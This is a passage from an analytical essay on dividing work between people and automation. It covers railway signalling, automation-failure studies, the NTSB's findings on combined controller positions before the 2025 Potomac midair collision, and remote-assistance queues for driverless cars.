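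The observers could not tell how much signallers took in while sitting back. But signallers often intervened straight after a spell of passive monitoring, so they must have been taking in something. The researchers suggested that experts sit back to save effort when they expect no decisions, and sit up when they expect to make one. Laboratory researchers usually take a less favourable view of passive monitoring.

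After each session the signallers filled in a questionnaire with 19 statements about ARS. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, and most strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. This may be because understanding ARS lets signallers leave it alone, or because those who leave it alone never discover what they have misunderstood. The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers found nine significant results in 57 comparisons, which tested each of the 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, and about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

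### Taking over after automation fails

Experimenters have to make automation fail to find out whether it leaves people unready to take over. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris did this with an expert system that helped people with a navigation task. After it failed, people with lower awareness took longer to make their own decisions. People coped worst after full automation and better when they had kept part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people process information less well when they only receive it than when they have to use it.

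Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, asked which part of the work mattered for operator awareness. They divided a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They then assigned different combinations of these to the computer and had 30 people complete simulation trials in which the automation sometimes failed.

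Automating the last function, carrying out the action, helped performance most while everything worked. It was also the function whose loss left people worse off when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and raised awareness but improved performance only slightly. When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. The effect of automation therefore depends on which part of the work the person gives up, not only on how much is automated.

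This evidence suggests that ARS automates the function that is most awkward for signallers to lose, since it does nearly all the routing. Signallers take back some of that work by habitually setting routes before ARS does.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe two experiments with students that support the same conclusion. In the first, by Lorenz and colleagues, an automated assistant helped to manage faults at one of three levels. At the lowest, it guided the student's search for the fault; at the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do; and at the highest, it acted by itself unless the student vetoed the action within 45 seconds. In the 10% of trials where the assistant gave no help, students who had used either of the two higher levels did worse, while those who had used the lowest performed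 more consistently. This was partly because students with more help had changed what information they looked at.

In the second, Manzey and colleagues had students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students did better with any level of help than they did manually, and better still with more help. But they followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have, and this rate was about the same at every level of help. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that some of the improvement at high levels may have come from students accepting the system's actions without checking them.

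*Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, by Edwards, Homola and colleagues, describes an experiment that measured how quickly eight former controllers, each with 23 to 29.5 years of experience, spotted pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. Traffic was about 20% heavier than the sector's usual maximum of 18 aircraft. Spotting conflicts was always the controller's job, but responsibility for the other work varied. That work consisted of routine tasks, such as accepting aircraft from the neighbouring sector and handing them on, and decisions, such as answering requests from pilots.

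The controllers took an average of 340 seconds to identify a conflict when the computer did everything else, counted from when both aircraft appeared on the screen. When they kept the routine tasks, they took 282 seconds, significantly less than in any other condition, including the one where they did all the work. They also answered questions about the traffic faster when they had the routine tasks, a sign of better awareness. Accepting and handing on each aircraft probably made them look at it.

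This finding is troubling for anyone allocating work, because routine hand-offs are the first thing a designer would automate. Edwards and colleagues could not rule out an innocent explanation for part of it. Controllers with time to spare sometimes let a situation develop before they declare a conflict, to avoid turning an aircraft needlessly. That would not explain the slower answers to questions about the traffic.

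### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call the general pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, rest the claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

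The meta-analysis first ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment, from least to most. It then calculated a rank correlation, τ, between that ranking and each outcome. Leaving aside a correction for ties, the calculation takes every pair of versions and asks whether the outcome was higher or lower with more automation:

τ = (pairs where it was higher − pairs where it was lower) ÷ all pairs

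Three versions make three pairs, so if performance after a failure was lower in two pairs and higher in one, τ is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. The average τ across experiments was 0.51 for performance in routine running, −0.34 for performance when people had to take over by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. For workload it was −0.24, just short of statistical significance. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as ARS does.

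A τ gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer cannot use these averages to predict whether a takeover will be two seconds slower or two minutes slower. The averages also hide differences between experiments. The 1995 navigation experiment contributed −0.84 for both awareness and takeover. The 1999 experiment with 30 people contributed 0.60 for awareness and 0.03 for takeover, because a single ranking combined functions that had opposite effects.

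Nearly all of the evidence came from simple tasks, and much of it from students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with a computer that took over more and more of the steps. Awareness increased with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload and performance in handling failures did not change.

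Jamieson and Skraaning had already been moving towards this view in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides that reviewed four nuclear simulator studies from 1998 to 2009. In the 2009 study, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators unfamiliar with the automation had to help when systems failed. Experts searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm to performance had not occurred. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures.

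Their slides also compare six studies that they class as complex work, including two of their own. Awareness did not fall with more automation in any of the five studies that measured it. Some of the six fit that class only loosely. The slides list the participants of the 2002 study as licensed operators, but say elsewhere that most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

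The 1998 study led to a more basic objection. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to work out how automated each of six realistic scenarios was by counting which automatic devices were active and for how long, but almost any ranking was possible depending on the formula. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they went on to ask why design guidance relied on a model with such doubtful predictions.

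### What could reconcile the two sides

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not tested their claim, because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed, while the computerised procedures kept working and helped the crew deal with it, so it would be no surprise if better procedures led to equal or better results. The lumberjack effect concerns a system that suddenly stops helping or recommends the wrong step.

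This is the strongest point in the reply, and it also applies to the signallers, because ARS kept running when the platform closed. Both experiments tested how people handle a disturbance while the automation is working, which is what they do most of the time. They cannot show what happens when a signaller has to notice that ARS is about to hold the wrong train. In the London control room in 1992, the fault was in the automation rather than in the operation it managed.

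The two sides also measured different things and called both awareness. The nuclear crews had to say which plant readings were important at a given moment. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They preferred to ask operators for current values. Knowing which readings matter still helps a person who has to take over, but it depends partly on training, which this kind of experiment does not change.

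The rise in awareness was also statistically marginal, with a significance level of 0.05 in the 2018 slides for what appears to be the same experiment. The slides give a much clearer result for the crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they had felt, which fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. They also doubted that eight crews were enough to show that performance had not changed, and noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison.

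Expertise may explain some of the difference. Nuclear operators work in crews, follow written procedures and practise failures on simulators. O'Hara and Higgins warned that most research on changing levels of automation used students with little training, on desktop versions of real systems. In one experiment they describe, graduate students shutting down a simulated reactor performed better and had less workload with more automation, but their awareness was poorer. Qing Tao found the same combination in experiments with paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. So the nuclear setting alone does not remove the effect.

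Experience does not reliably do so either. The former controllers in the study by Edwards and colleagues had decades of experience, and they were still less aware of the traffic when the computer took their routine tasks. Balfe and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which a conflict-detection aid improved experienced controllers' performance only when it identified every conflict correctly. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. In their comparison, Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless score that experiment as showing no effect of the degree of automation.

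Another possible explanation is what people do with the time that automation frees. O'Hara and Higgins summarise the mechanism behind the lumberjack effect by saying that lower workload lets operators turn to other things, so they stop attending to what the automation controls. A crew working through a procedure in a simulator has little else to turn to, but students in the laboratory often have two or three tasks at once, as does an operator whose scheduling software assigns her other work. If this is right, the same automation could be harmless to a signaller who stays at a quiet desk but harmful to one who has also taken on the next desk. Awareness would then depend on the roster at least as much as on the level of automation, and none of these experiments varied the two separately.

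Overall, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one: people with limited training who have let a system choose and carry out actions tend to recover worse when that system fails. For professionals, it is still unclear how large the effect is and, in some cases, whether it exists. Planners should not assume that licensed staff are unaffected, because the best-known evidence for that comes from studies in which the automation kept working.

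Recent work has not closed the gap. Researchers have moved on to debating what should count as an automation failure, and a classification proposed in 2024 drew fifteen published commentaries. Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-offs as clear, based on the 2014 meta-analysis. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) returned to simulated nuclear operation to study the effects of automation on workload and trust. In road traffic, findings were mixed before Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies showed drivers looking away from the road much more when the automation was on.

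The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has directly studied the question of whom to test. It ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator to compare the two groups.

### Handing the task back

If operators lose track of what is happening because they no longer do the work, an allocator could return that work to them from time to time. This is a form of *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work between person and machine changes while the system is running.

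Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested the idea in a flight simulation with people who were not professional pilots. In three 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They were supposed to notice when the automation missed an engine fault. For one group, the automation monitored the engines throughout. Two other groups took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle, one on a fixed schedule and the other depending partly on how well the participant was performing.

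For the first 40 minutes, all three groups were poor at noticing failures. The two groups that did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures in the periods of automation that followed. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. This is a relative increase, so people who had been catching 30% of failures would now catch about 50%.

Short periods of manual routing would probably lower performance only slightly. In the signalling experiment, manual routing scored 9.7 points below ARS. If signallers took over for ten minutes in every 90 and lost performance at the same rate, the average score would drop by about one point, from 84.8% to 83.8%. This estimate is rough because the scores came from runs that were half disruption. Expert signallers already intervene about 9% of the time, so they may gain less from taking over than people who had not touched the engines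 for 40 minutes.

O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures. They do report related evidence from a simulated chemical plant, where trainee operators who had practised with varying amounts of automation understood its role better than those who had trained mostly by hand or mostly with high automation. Their level of automation changed only between trials, so a plant could get this benefit through training, without an allocator that reassigns work during a shift.

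Changing the level of automation in mid-task can also disrupt people's work. In one experiment, students played Tetris with and without an automatic projection of where each block would land. Turning the projection on or off interrupted their mental rotation of the blocks. In another experiment, with simulated unmanned ground vehicles, switching hurt performance when participants were already busy. The signallers' workload during the platform closure suggests that an allocator that returned work to people because the system was in difficulty would do so when they were already busy, and so when the switch was likely to hurt their performance.

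Who starts the change also matters. Kidwell and colleagues compared changes that the operator ordered with changes that the system made when performance shifted. People performed better and felt more confident when they ordered the changes, but their workload was higher. The extra work is a problem for an operator who wants help because she is already overloaded. It matters less if the purpose is practice, because she can choose a quiet quarter of an hour when trains are on time and setting a few routes slowly will cause little delay.

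## Combined controller positions at Washington National Airport, 2025

On 29 January 2025, one controller in the tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport was working two positions. A supervisor had combined them that afternoon, and no new automation was involved. At 20:48 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner arriving from Wichita collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Like the McCain case, this is not a test of allocation software, but it shows how combining positions affects awareness, whether a person or software decides to combine them.

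### What changes when the posts merge

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes three tower positions that handled aircraft in flight near the airport. The local controller separated arrivals and departures. The helicopter controller cleared helicopters along their routes, kept them apart from the airliners and warned pilots about nearby traffic. The assistant local controller watched the sky and the radar display and alerted the local controller to conflicts. An operations supervisor oversaw the controllers and decided when to combine or separate positions.

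When the local and helicopter positions merged, the local controller handled all the aircraft, and the assistant had to monitor two radio frequencies. The frequencies stayed separate, partly to make the positions easier to split again. Every pilot could hear the controller, but helicopter and airliner crews could not hear each other. The Black Hawk's crew therefore did not hear the airliner accept a change of runway, and the airliner's crew did not hear the helicopter report its position.

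Some of the tower's controllers liked combining the positions. One told investigators it helped him "build a bigger picture" and spared him back and forth with a colleague. Others preferred separate positions because another controller was watching and the radio was less congested. One of them thought combining positions could reduce awareness because the controller had to keep dividing his attention.

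These views are compatible. Merging the posts gives the local controller the helicopters to handle but spares him from coordinating with a second controller, so it makes his job harder whenever the helicopters need more attention than the coordination would. A single helicopter on a quiet afternoon may need less, while five at night probably need more.

### The last twenty minutes

The number of aircraft that the local controller was handling varied between 7 and 12 in the last 20 minutes. The NTSB counted them at several moments from radar and radio recordings:

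| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Ninety seconds before the collision, one controller was handling twelve aircraft, seven of them airplanes and five helicopters. If the positions had been separate, one controller would have handled the airplanes and another the helicopters.

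The controller and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, so he was speaking or listening for 72 of the 120 seconds. The other 48 seconds, divided evenly, would have given him four seconds for each of the 12 aircraft. The NTSB cited research showing that radio calls reliably draw a controller's attention to the aircraft concerned, although he could look at one aircraft while talking to another. In those two minutes he was talking mostly to aircraft south and west-southwest of the airport, and the collision happened half a mile southeast of it.

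Arrivals on the main runway were too close together for waiting airplanes to take off, so the controller asked the airliner's crew to land on a shorter one, runway 33, whose approach crossed the helicopter route along the river. At 20:46:02 he told the Black Hawk's crew about the airliner, which was then about 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight, and the controller approved his request for "visual separation", which meant that the helicopter's crew would keep clear of the airliner by eye.

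Over the next minute and a half, the controller lined up a departure and cleared it for take-off, told a landed airplane to keep rolling, and answered two more helicopters. He meant to tell the airliner's crew about the Black Hawk but expected the plane to land before the paths crossed.

An automatic conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. It was less likely to attract the controller's attention because such alerts could be heard behind 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour. Researchers have estimated that 81 to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. He responded about six seconds later by asking the helicopter's crew whether they had the airliner in sight. Three seconds after that, he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words.

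The controller had radio access, full authority and the necessary qualification to intervene throughout, but he did not know he needed to until the alert, and then he had very little time. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to manoeuvre, could still have averted the collision. He asked a question instead, and the investigators thought a likely reason was that, under pressure, this took less thought than composing a safety alert.

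The assistant controller was supposed to notice what the controller missed. She was writing down helicopter activity when she heard the alert and the controller's question. The NTSB found that she should have watched the sky and left the notes until later, but combining the positions had also given her more to follow. In the previous month she had worked 1 hour 37 minutes as assistant and no time at the helicopter position, because her usual job was managing traffic flow.

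### An inherited decision

A supervisor had merged the posts at 15:40, more than five hours before the collision at 20:48. The supervisor on duty at the time of the collision said that a different supervisor had made the decision, that the arrangement was "standard", and that he saw no reason to change it. But under the tower's written procedures, the helicopter post should normally have been separate from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays, though the supervisor or controller-in-charge could merge it at their discretion. On that Wednesday, the two posts had been separate for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes.

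Three certified controllers and a trainee were on break that evening, and the supervisor agreed that he had enough staff to separate the combined positions. The NTSB concluded that understaffing did not cause the positions to be combined and that they should have been separate given the traffic.

Nobody could establish why the first supervisor had combined the positions. The tower's January 2023 procedures had required supervisors to log the reason. A June 2023 change removed an older requirement to log when positions were combined or separated, and the June 2024 edition removed the requirement to log the reason. Investigators could still reconstruct the times from records of who was working each position. The NTSB thought that dropping the log made supervisors less likely to weigh the risks. A log would not have guaranteed that they did, since earlier inspections had found that supervisors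 did not always make the required entries.

The supervisor on duty had a list of seven things to consider, including weather, staffing and the number of helicopters, but no guidance on how to weigh them. He later recalled the tower working "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, but the recordings show three to five on frequency at the moments counted in the last 20 minutes. He rated the traffic's complexity at 2 on a five-point scale, while the assistant rated it at 4 and the local controller at 3 or 4. By the test of *H* against *k*, merging might have been reasonable for the traffic he remembered, but not for the traffic the controller had.

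The supervisor had been working in the tower for over four hours, with no more than three minutes between one position and the next. He had spent the last two hours and 25 minutes in the supervisor's post. Under their union agreement, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement did not cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that long duty and complacency had probably made him less alert. It inferred this from his hours, his poor recall and research on vigilance, without measuring his alertness. It considered fatigue from lack of sleep separately and thought it unlikely.

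The local controller could have asked for a separate helicopter controller. He said he had thought about it 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was "starting to become a little overwhelmed". Then a helicopter left and the work seemed manageable. The tower's procedures and training documents had no guidance on when or how to ask for relief, so he had to judge his own workload while he was busy. When traffic rose again in the last two minutes, he had little time left to ask for help.

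This arrangement relied on the controller and one other person to notice that the positions needed separating. The controller was busy, and the other person had a poor view of the controller's workload.

### How much the merger mattered

The NTSB put other causes first, namely that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot maximum along the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, although the airport's standard radar separation was 1½ miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The Black Hawk was at 278 feet when the aircraft collided, probably because its altimeters read about 100 feet too low.

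The route could work only if pilots saw each other. A former operations manager said that the tower relied on pilots' visual separation "99% of the time". But the night was dark, and the airliner was one of several points of light in front of the Black Hawk. The instructor pilot probably mistook another light for the airliner. Because of poor radio reception, he had already missed the word "circling", which would have suggested that the airliner was about to turn towards his route.

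A separate helicopter controller would have faced all of this too and, since visual separation was normal practice, would probably have approved it. But in the 91 seconds between the first warning and the conflict alert, a controller handling only the five helicopters would have had more time to check whether the Black Hawk was keeping clear. Even that might not have been enough. In a study of expert tower controllers that the NTSB cited, average detection times for abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The NTSB concluded that combining the positions increased the controller's workload and reduced his awareness, but said only that the helicopter "might have received" a better warning if the positions had been separate.

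Closing the route while airliners were using runway 33 would have prevented this collision even with merged posts. Separating the posts would only have improved the chances of preventing it, so the merger is a weaker explanation than the route. The merger still matters because the route left so little space between aircraft. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on this route or the one leading into it came within 500 feet of each other 348 times. The controllers' attention was one of the few remaining protections, and the merger reduced it.

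The workload also had causes outside the tower. Airlines bunched their flights, and the airport accepted up to 36 arrivals an hour in good weather on the runway in use. In 2023 the regional control centre asked to reduce that to 32, but district managers called the request "too political", according to the tower's operations manager. Separating the controller positions would have divided the traffic among more people without reducing it.

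### Recommendations and the FAA's response

The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA, four of which directly concern combining controller positions or the supervisors who decide to do so. It recommended that the FAA limit how long supervisors work without relief and give them a tool for assessing risk. It also recommended that the FAA study whether all aircraft should share one frequency when Washington National's local and helicopter positions are combined. The fourth recommendation is that every tower log when and why any position is combined with local control or a supervisor also takes a control position.

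The last recommendation would have preserved the reason for the 15:40 decision, but it would not necessarily have made anyone reconsider that decision when the evening rush began at 20:00, because the posts were already merged. If the merger had expired every hour unless someone renewed it, the decision would have come up again at 20:40, eight minutes before the collision. The proposed risk tool could serve the same purpose if supervisors had to use it throughout a shift, not just when they changed the arrangement.

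The FAA cut the maximum arrival rate to 30 an hour in February 2025 and removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts in March. In April, it listed the staffing and use of stand-alone control positions during heavy helicopter traffic as a subject for future analysis.

The FAA gave its official positions on the NTSB's recommendations in May 2026. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the Department of Transportation and its inspector general agreed at that stage to audit the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation, and the inspector general planned to begin a separate audit of the organisation's safety management by September.

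Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable on 14 September. One of these concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots directly. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. Such warnings would reach pilots regardless of how many aircraft a controller was handling. The total of 11 does not show how the NTSB rated the responses to its four recommendations on supervisors and combined positions.

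It was still unclear in November how much traffic the airport could handle, and the National Academies called for a comprehensive capacity assessment and stronger safety oversight, according to Ryan (2026) in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

### If software proposed the merger

Planners of high-altitude airspace already use software for a similar decision. They divide the sky into sectors, merge them when traffic is light and split them when it builds up. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, has a planning tool whose optimiser proposes which sectors to open and when, based on expected traffic and each sector's capacity.

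In its simplest form, such a program minimises the number of open posts while keeping the workload at each one below a limit. This saves staff but tends to fill each open post nearly to its limit, leaving the controller little spare attention for an unexpected arrival. Helicopters are particularly hard to forecast because many do not fly to a published timetable. In Washington, an Air Force helicopter and a medical helicopter both called the tower in the last 100 seconds before the collision.

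Software could still have counted the aircraft correctly, a clear advantage over the supervisor. Suppose a program had proposed separating the posts at ten aircraft and merging them again at eight, and a controller on break had needed five minutes to return and take over. These thresholds and the delay are invented, but the aircraft counts are real. The program would have called for a helicopter controller 13 minutes before the collision. The controller would have been in place eight minutes before it, and a minute later the program would have proposed sending the controller away. The program would have called again 3½ minutes before the collision, and the controller would have returned a minute and a half after it.

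If the program had waited for traffic to fall to five aircraft before proposing a merger, she would have stayed, because the count never dropped below seven. The threshold for merging posts again can therefore matter as much as the threshold for separating them. A manager looking for savings would be tempted to raise the merging threshold so that the posts merged sooner.

Programs that learn from past decisions have a different problem, because those decisions may be their only evidence of workload. In *Forecasting workload and airspace configuration with neural networks and tree search methods* (2010), David Gianazza trained a neural network on records from French control centres to estimate workload from measures such as the number of aircraft in a sector, the traffic about to enter and the number of crossing paths. Nobody had measured the controllers' workload directly, so he inferred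 it from how supervisors had arranged the sectors. A sector merged with others counted as low workload, one operated by itself as normal, and one split into smaller sectors as high. A search algorithm then used the network's estimates to choose a configuration, and he compared its choices with the configurations the centres had used.

This is a sensible way to get training data if supervisors usually merge sectors because traffic is light. In the Washington tower, however, merging had become standard practice. A network trained on records like those of 29 January would learn to classify 12 aircraft on a winter night as low workload. It would also score well when compared with past practice, because it would recommend what supervisors already did. A more relevant evaluation would put controllers in a simulator with the proposed merger and measure how quickly they noticed two aircraft converging.

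Software could automatically log every proposal and the traffic it was based on, replacing the abandoned log. But the out-of-the-loop problem would affect supervisors too, and the supervisor in Washington had lost track of the helicopters even without software to rely on. If a screen had shown that the combined positions were within limits, he would have had one more reason to leave them combined.

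Wrongly proposing to merge the posts is a much more serious mistake for a program than wrongly proposing to separate them. The first removes a person who might have seen a collision coming, while the second shortens somebody's break. A cautious design would therefore let the program call for an extra controller but require the supervisor to decide when that controller can leave and to give a reason.

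## Remote assistance for driverless cars

The controller in the Washington tower had every aircraft he was responsible for on his radio and radar, whereas the people who help driverless cars usually see a car only after it has sent them a question. Software in the car drives and determines when to involve a person, and other software determines which person.

### From question to answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks give information or advice, and if nobody answers, the truck must still be able to do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway.

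Waymo gave Markey the fullest account of how requests for help are handled. When a car's driving system meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, which software assigns to a free assistant certified for that type of task. Tasks range in complexity from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant answers and returns to the pool. Waymo told Markey that the average wait for advice is "a matter of seconds". The driving system keeps working on the problem during that time and resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. It can also reject the advice.

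Assistants at Motional, another robotaxi company, view data from the car's outside cameras and sensors. The car also sends them a plan, which they can approve or replace with another path. Zoox's assistants can see the driving system's next planned action.

In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance in real time, rather than advising the car. This depends heavily on the radio link. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A longer delay is acceptable for advice because the car continues to avoid collisions by itself.

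Two of the companies have tools that come close to remote driving or cross into it:

| Company | Where the assistants work | The most they can do to move a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve a driving choice |
| Motional | Nevada | Suggest a path, or direct the car to move or stop |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input |
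| Tesla | Texas and California | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path |

Waymo told Markey that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Only its Event Response Team may use the tool. This team of senior assistants in the United States also deals with collisions and the police.

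Waymo's remote assistants do not watch cars for problems, and Tesla's can connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. An assistant may have the skill and authority to help, but she learns of the situation and gains access to the car only when a request arrives. She therefore cannot help a car whose software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, three of them in one incident, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department's complaint was about the cars' driving, not the remote assistants, but if a car does not recognise a construction zone, the zone will not prompt it to request assistance.

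### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo acknowledged that delays from the backlog had in some cases added to congestion on already jammed streets.

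In this account, the remote assistants had working tools and were allowed to answer, but too many cars were waiting for them. Waymo did not say how many requests there were, how long they went unanswered or how many cars were stuck.

Waymo responded with a software update intended to make its cars ask people for help less often. The update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often an assistant's answer changed what a car was about to do. If assistants almost always confirmed the car's choice, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they regularly stopped cars from pulling out at the wrong moment, the update removed a useful intervention point. Markey asked each company what proportion of sessions altered the driving plan, but Waymo withheld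 the figure as confidential.

Waymo calls its system "level 4", meaning that within set conditions it can drive and bring itself to a safe stop without a person. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, the better label is arguably "level 3", which requires a person to be ready to take over. He wants the standard for these levels to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state to wait in.

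This objection is stronger than it may look, because the companies' main assurance is that a car remains safe when no remote operator answers. A car stopped at a junction may be safe for its passenger but can still hold up a fire engine.

### How the queue grows

Smith had also seen companies across the industry manage requests badly when they received more than their assistants could handle. He suggested that poor sorting and assignment could cause much longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone.

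A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the shortage itself causes delay. Suppose 20 assistants each need one minute per request, so together they clear 20 a minute. If cars send 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. More generally, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the assistants can clear *s*, then after *t* minutes

queue = (*a* − *s*) × *t*

wait for a new request = queue ÷ *s*

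After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant, even though the assistants are answering as fast as usual. If demand then falls to 15 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 5 a minute, so it takes another hour to clear.

These waits are far longer than the transmission delays that Markey's office examined. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from its centres abroad and 150 milliseconds from those in the United States. A 15-minute wait is 3,600 times as long as the larger figure. A regulator who examined only transmission delays could miss the long waits, even on a day when cars were blocking the streets.

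Sorting the requests by urgency would help the cars that most need a quick answer. Suppose 3 of the 30 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle. If assistants take those first, they can answer them almost immediately and still clear 17 others a minute. After half an hour, a new request from any other car would wait about 18 minutes instead of 15, which matters little if the car is standing at the kerb.

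To do this, the assignment software would have to know which cars are in the way. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one car before answering the next would help. He thought this would be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Blocked cars may also send further requests, so the backlog would add to itself, as it did in the London ambulance control room.

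### How many cars per assistant

Waymo told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Waymo treated its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses assistants overseas.

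All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the rate. Its cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took an assistant one minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles driven, though the real rate may be far lower.

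The argument for such a small staff is good. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited showed that people are poor at watching for rare events, so employing someone to watch each car would waste most of that person's attention. An assistant who receives a specific question has a reason to look. Because cars rarely need help at the same moment, one large shared pool of assistants also copes with chance variation in demand much better than several small pools.

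Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, at random times, and each request takes a minute. On average 50 requests are in progress at once, and 70 assistants are enough about 99.7% of the time. If a company divided the same cars and staff equally among ten separate centres, each would have 7 assistants for an average of 5 requests, and would be short of staff about 13% of the time. Waymo's centres can take over one another's work, so the company gets much of the benefit of a single pool of staff.

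A power cut undermines the calculation because requests no longer come at random times. If 500 of those cars were in a blacked-out city and each asked for confirmation every five minutes, they would add 100 requests a minute. Total demand would be about twice what 70 assistants could answer. Having centres in several places protects Waymo against the loss of a building, but does not increase the number of assistants available.

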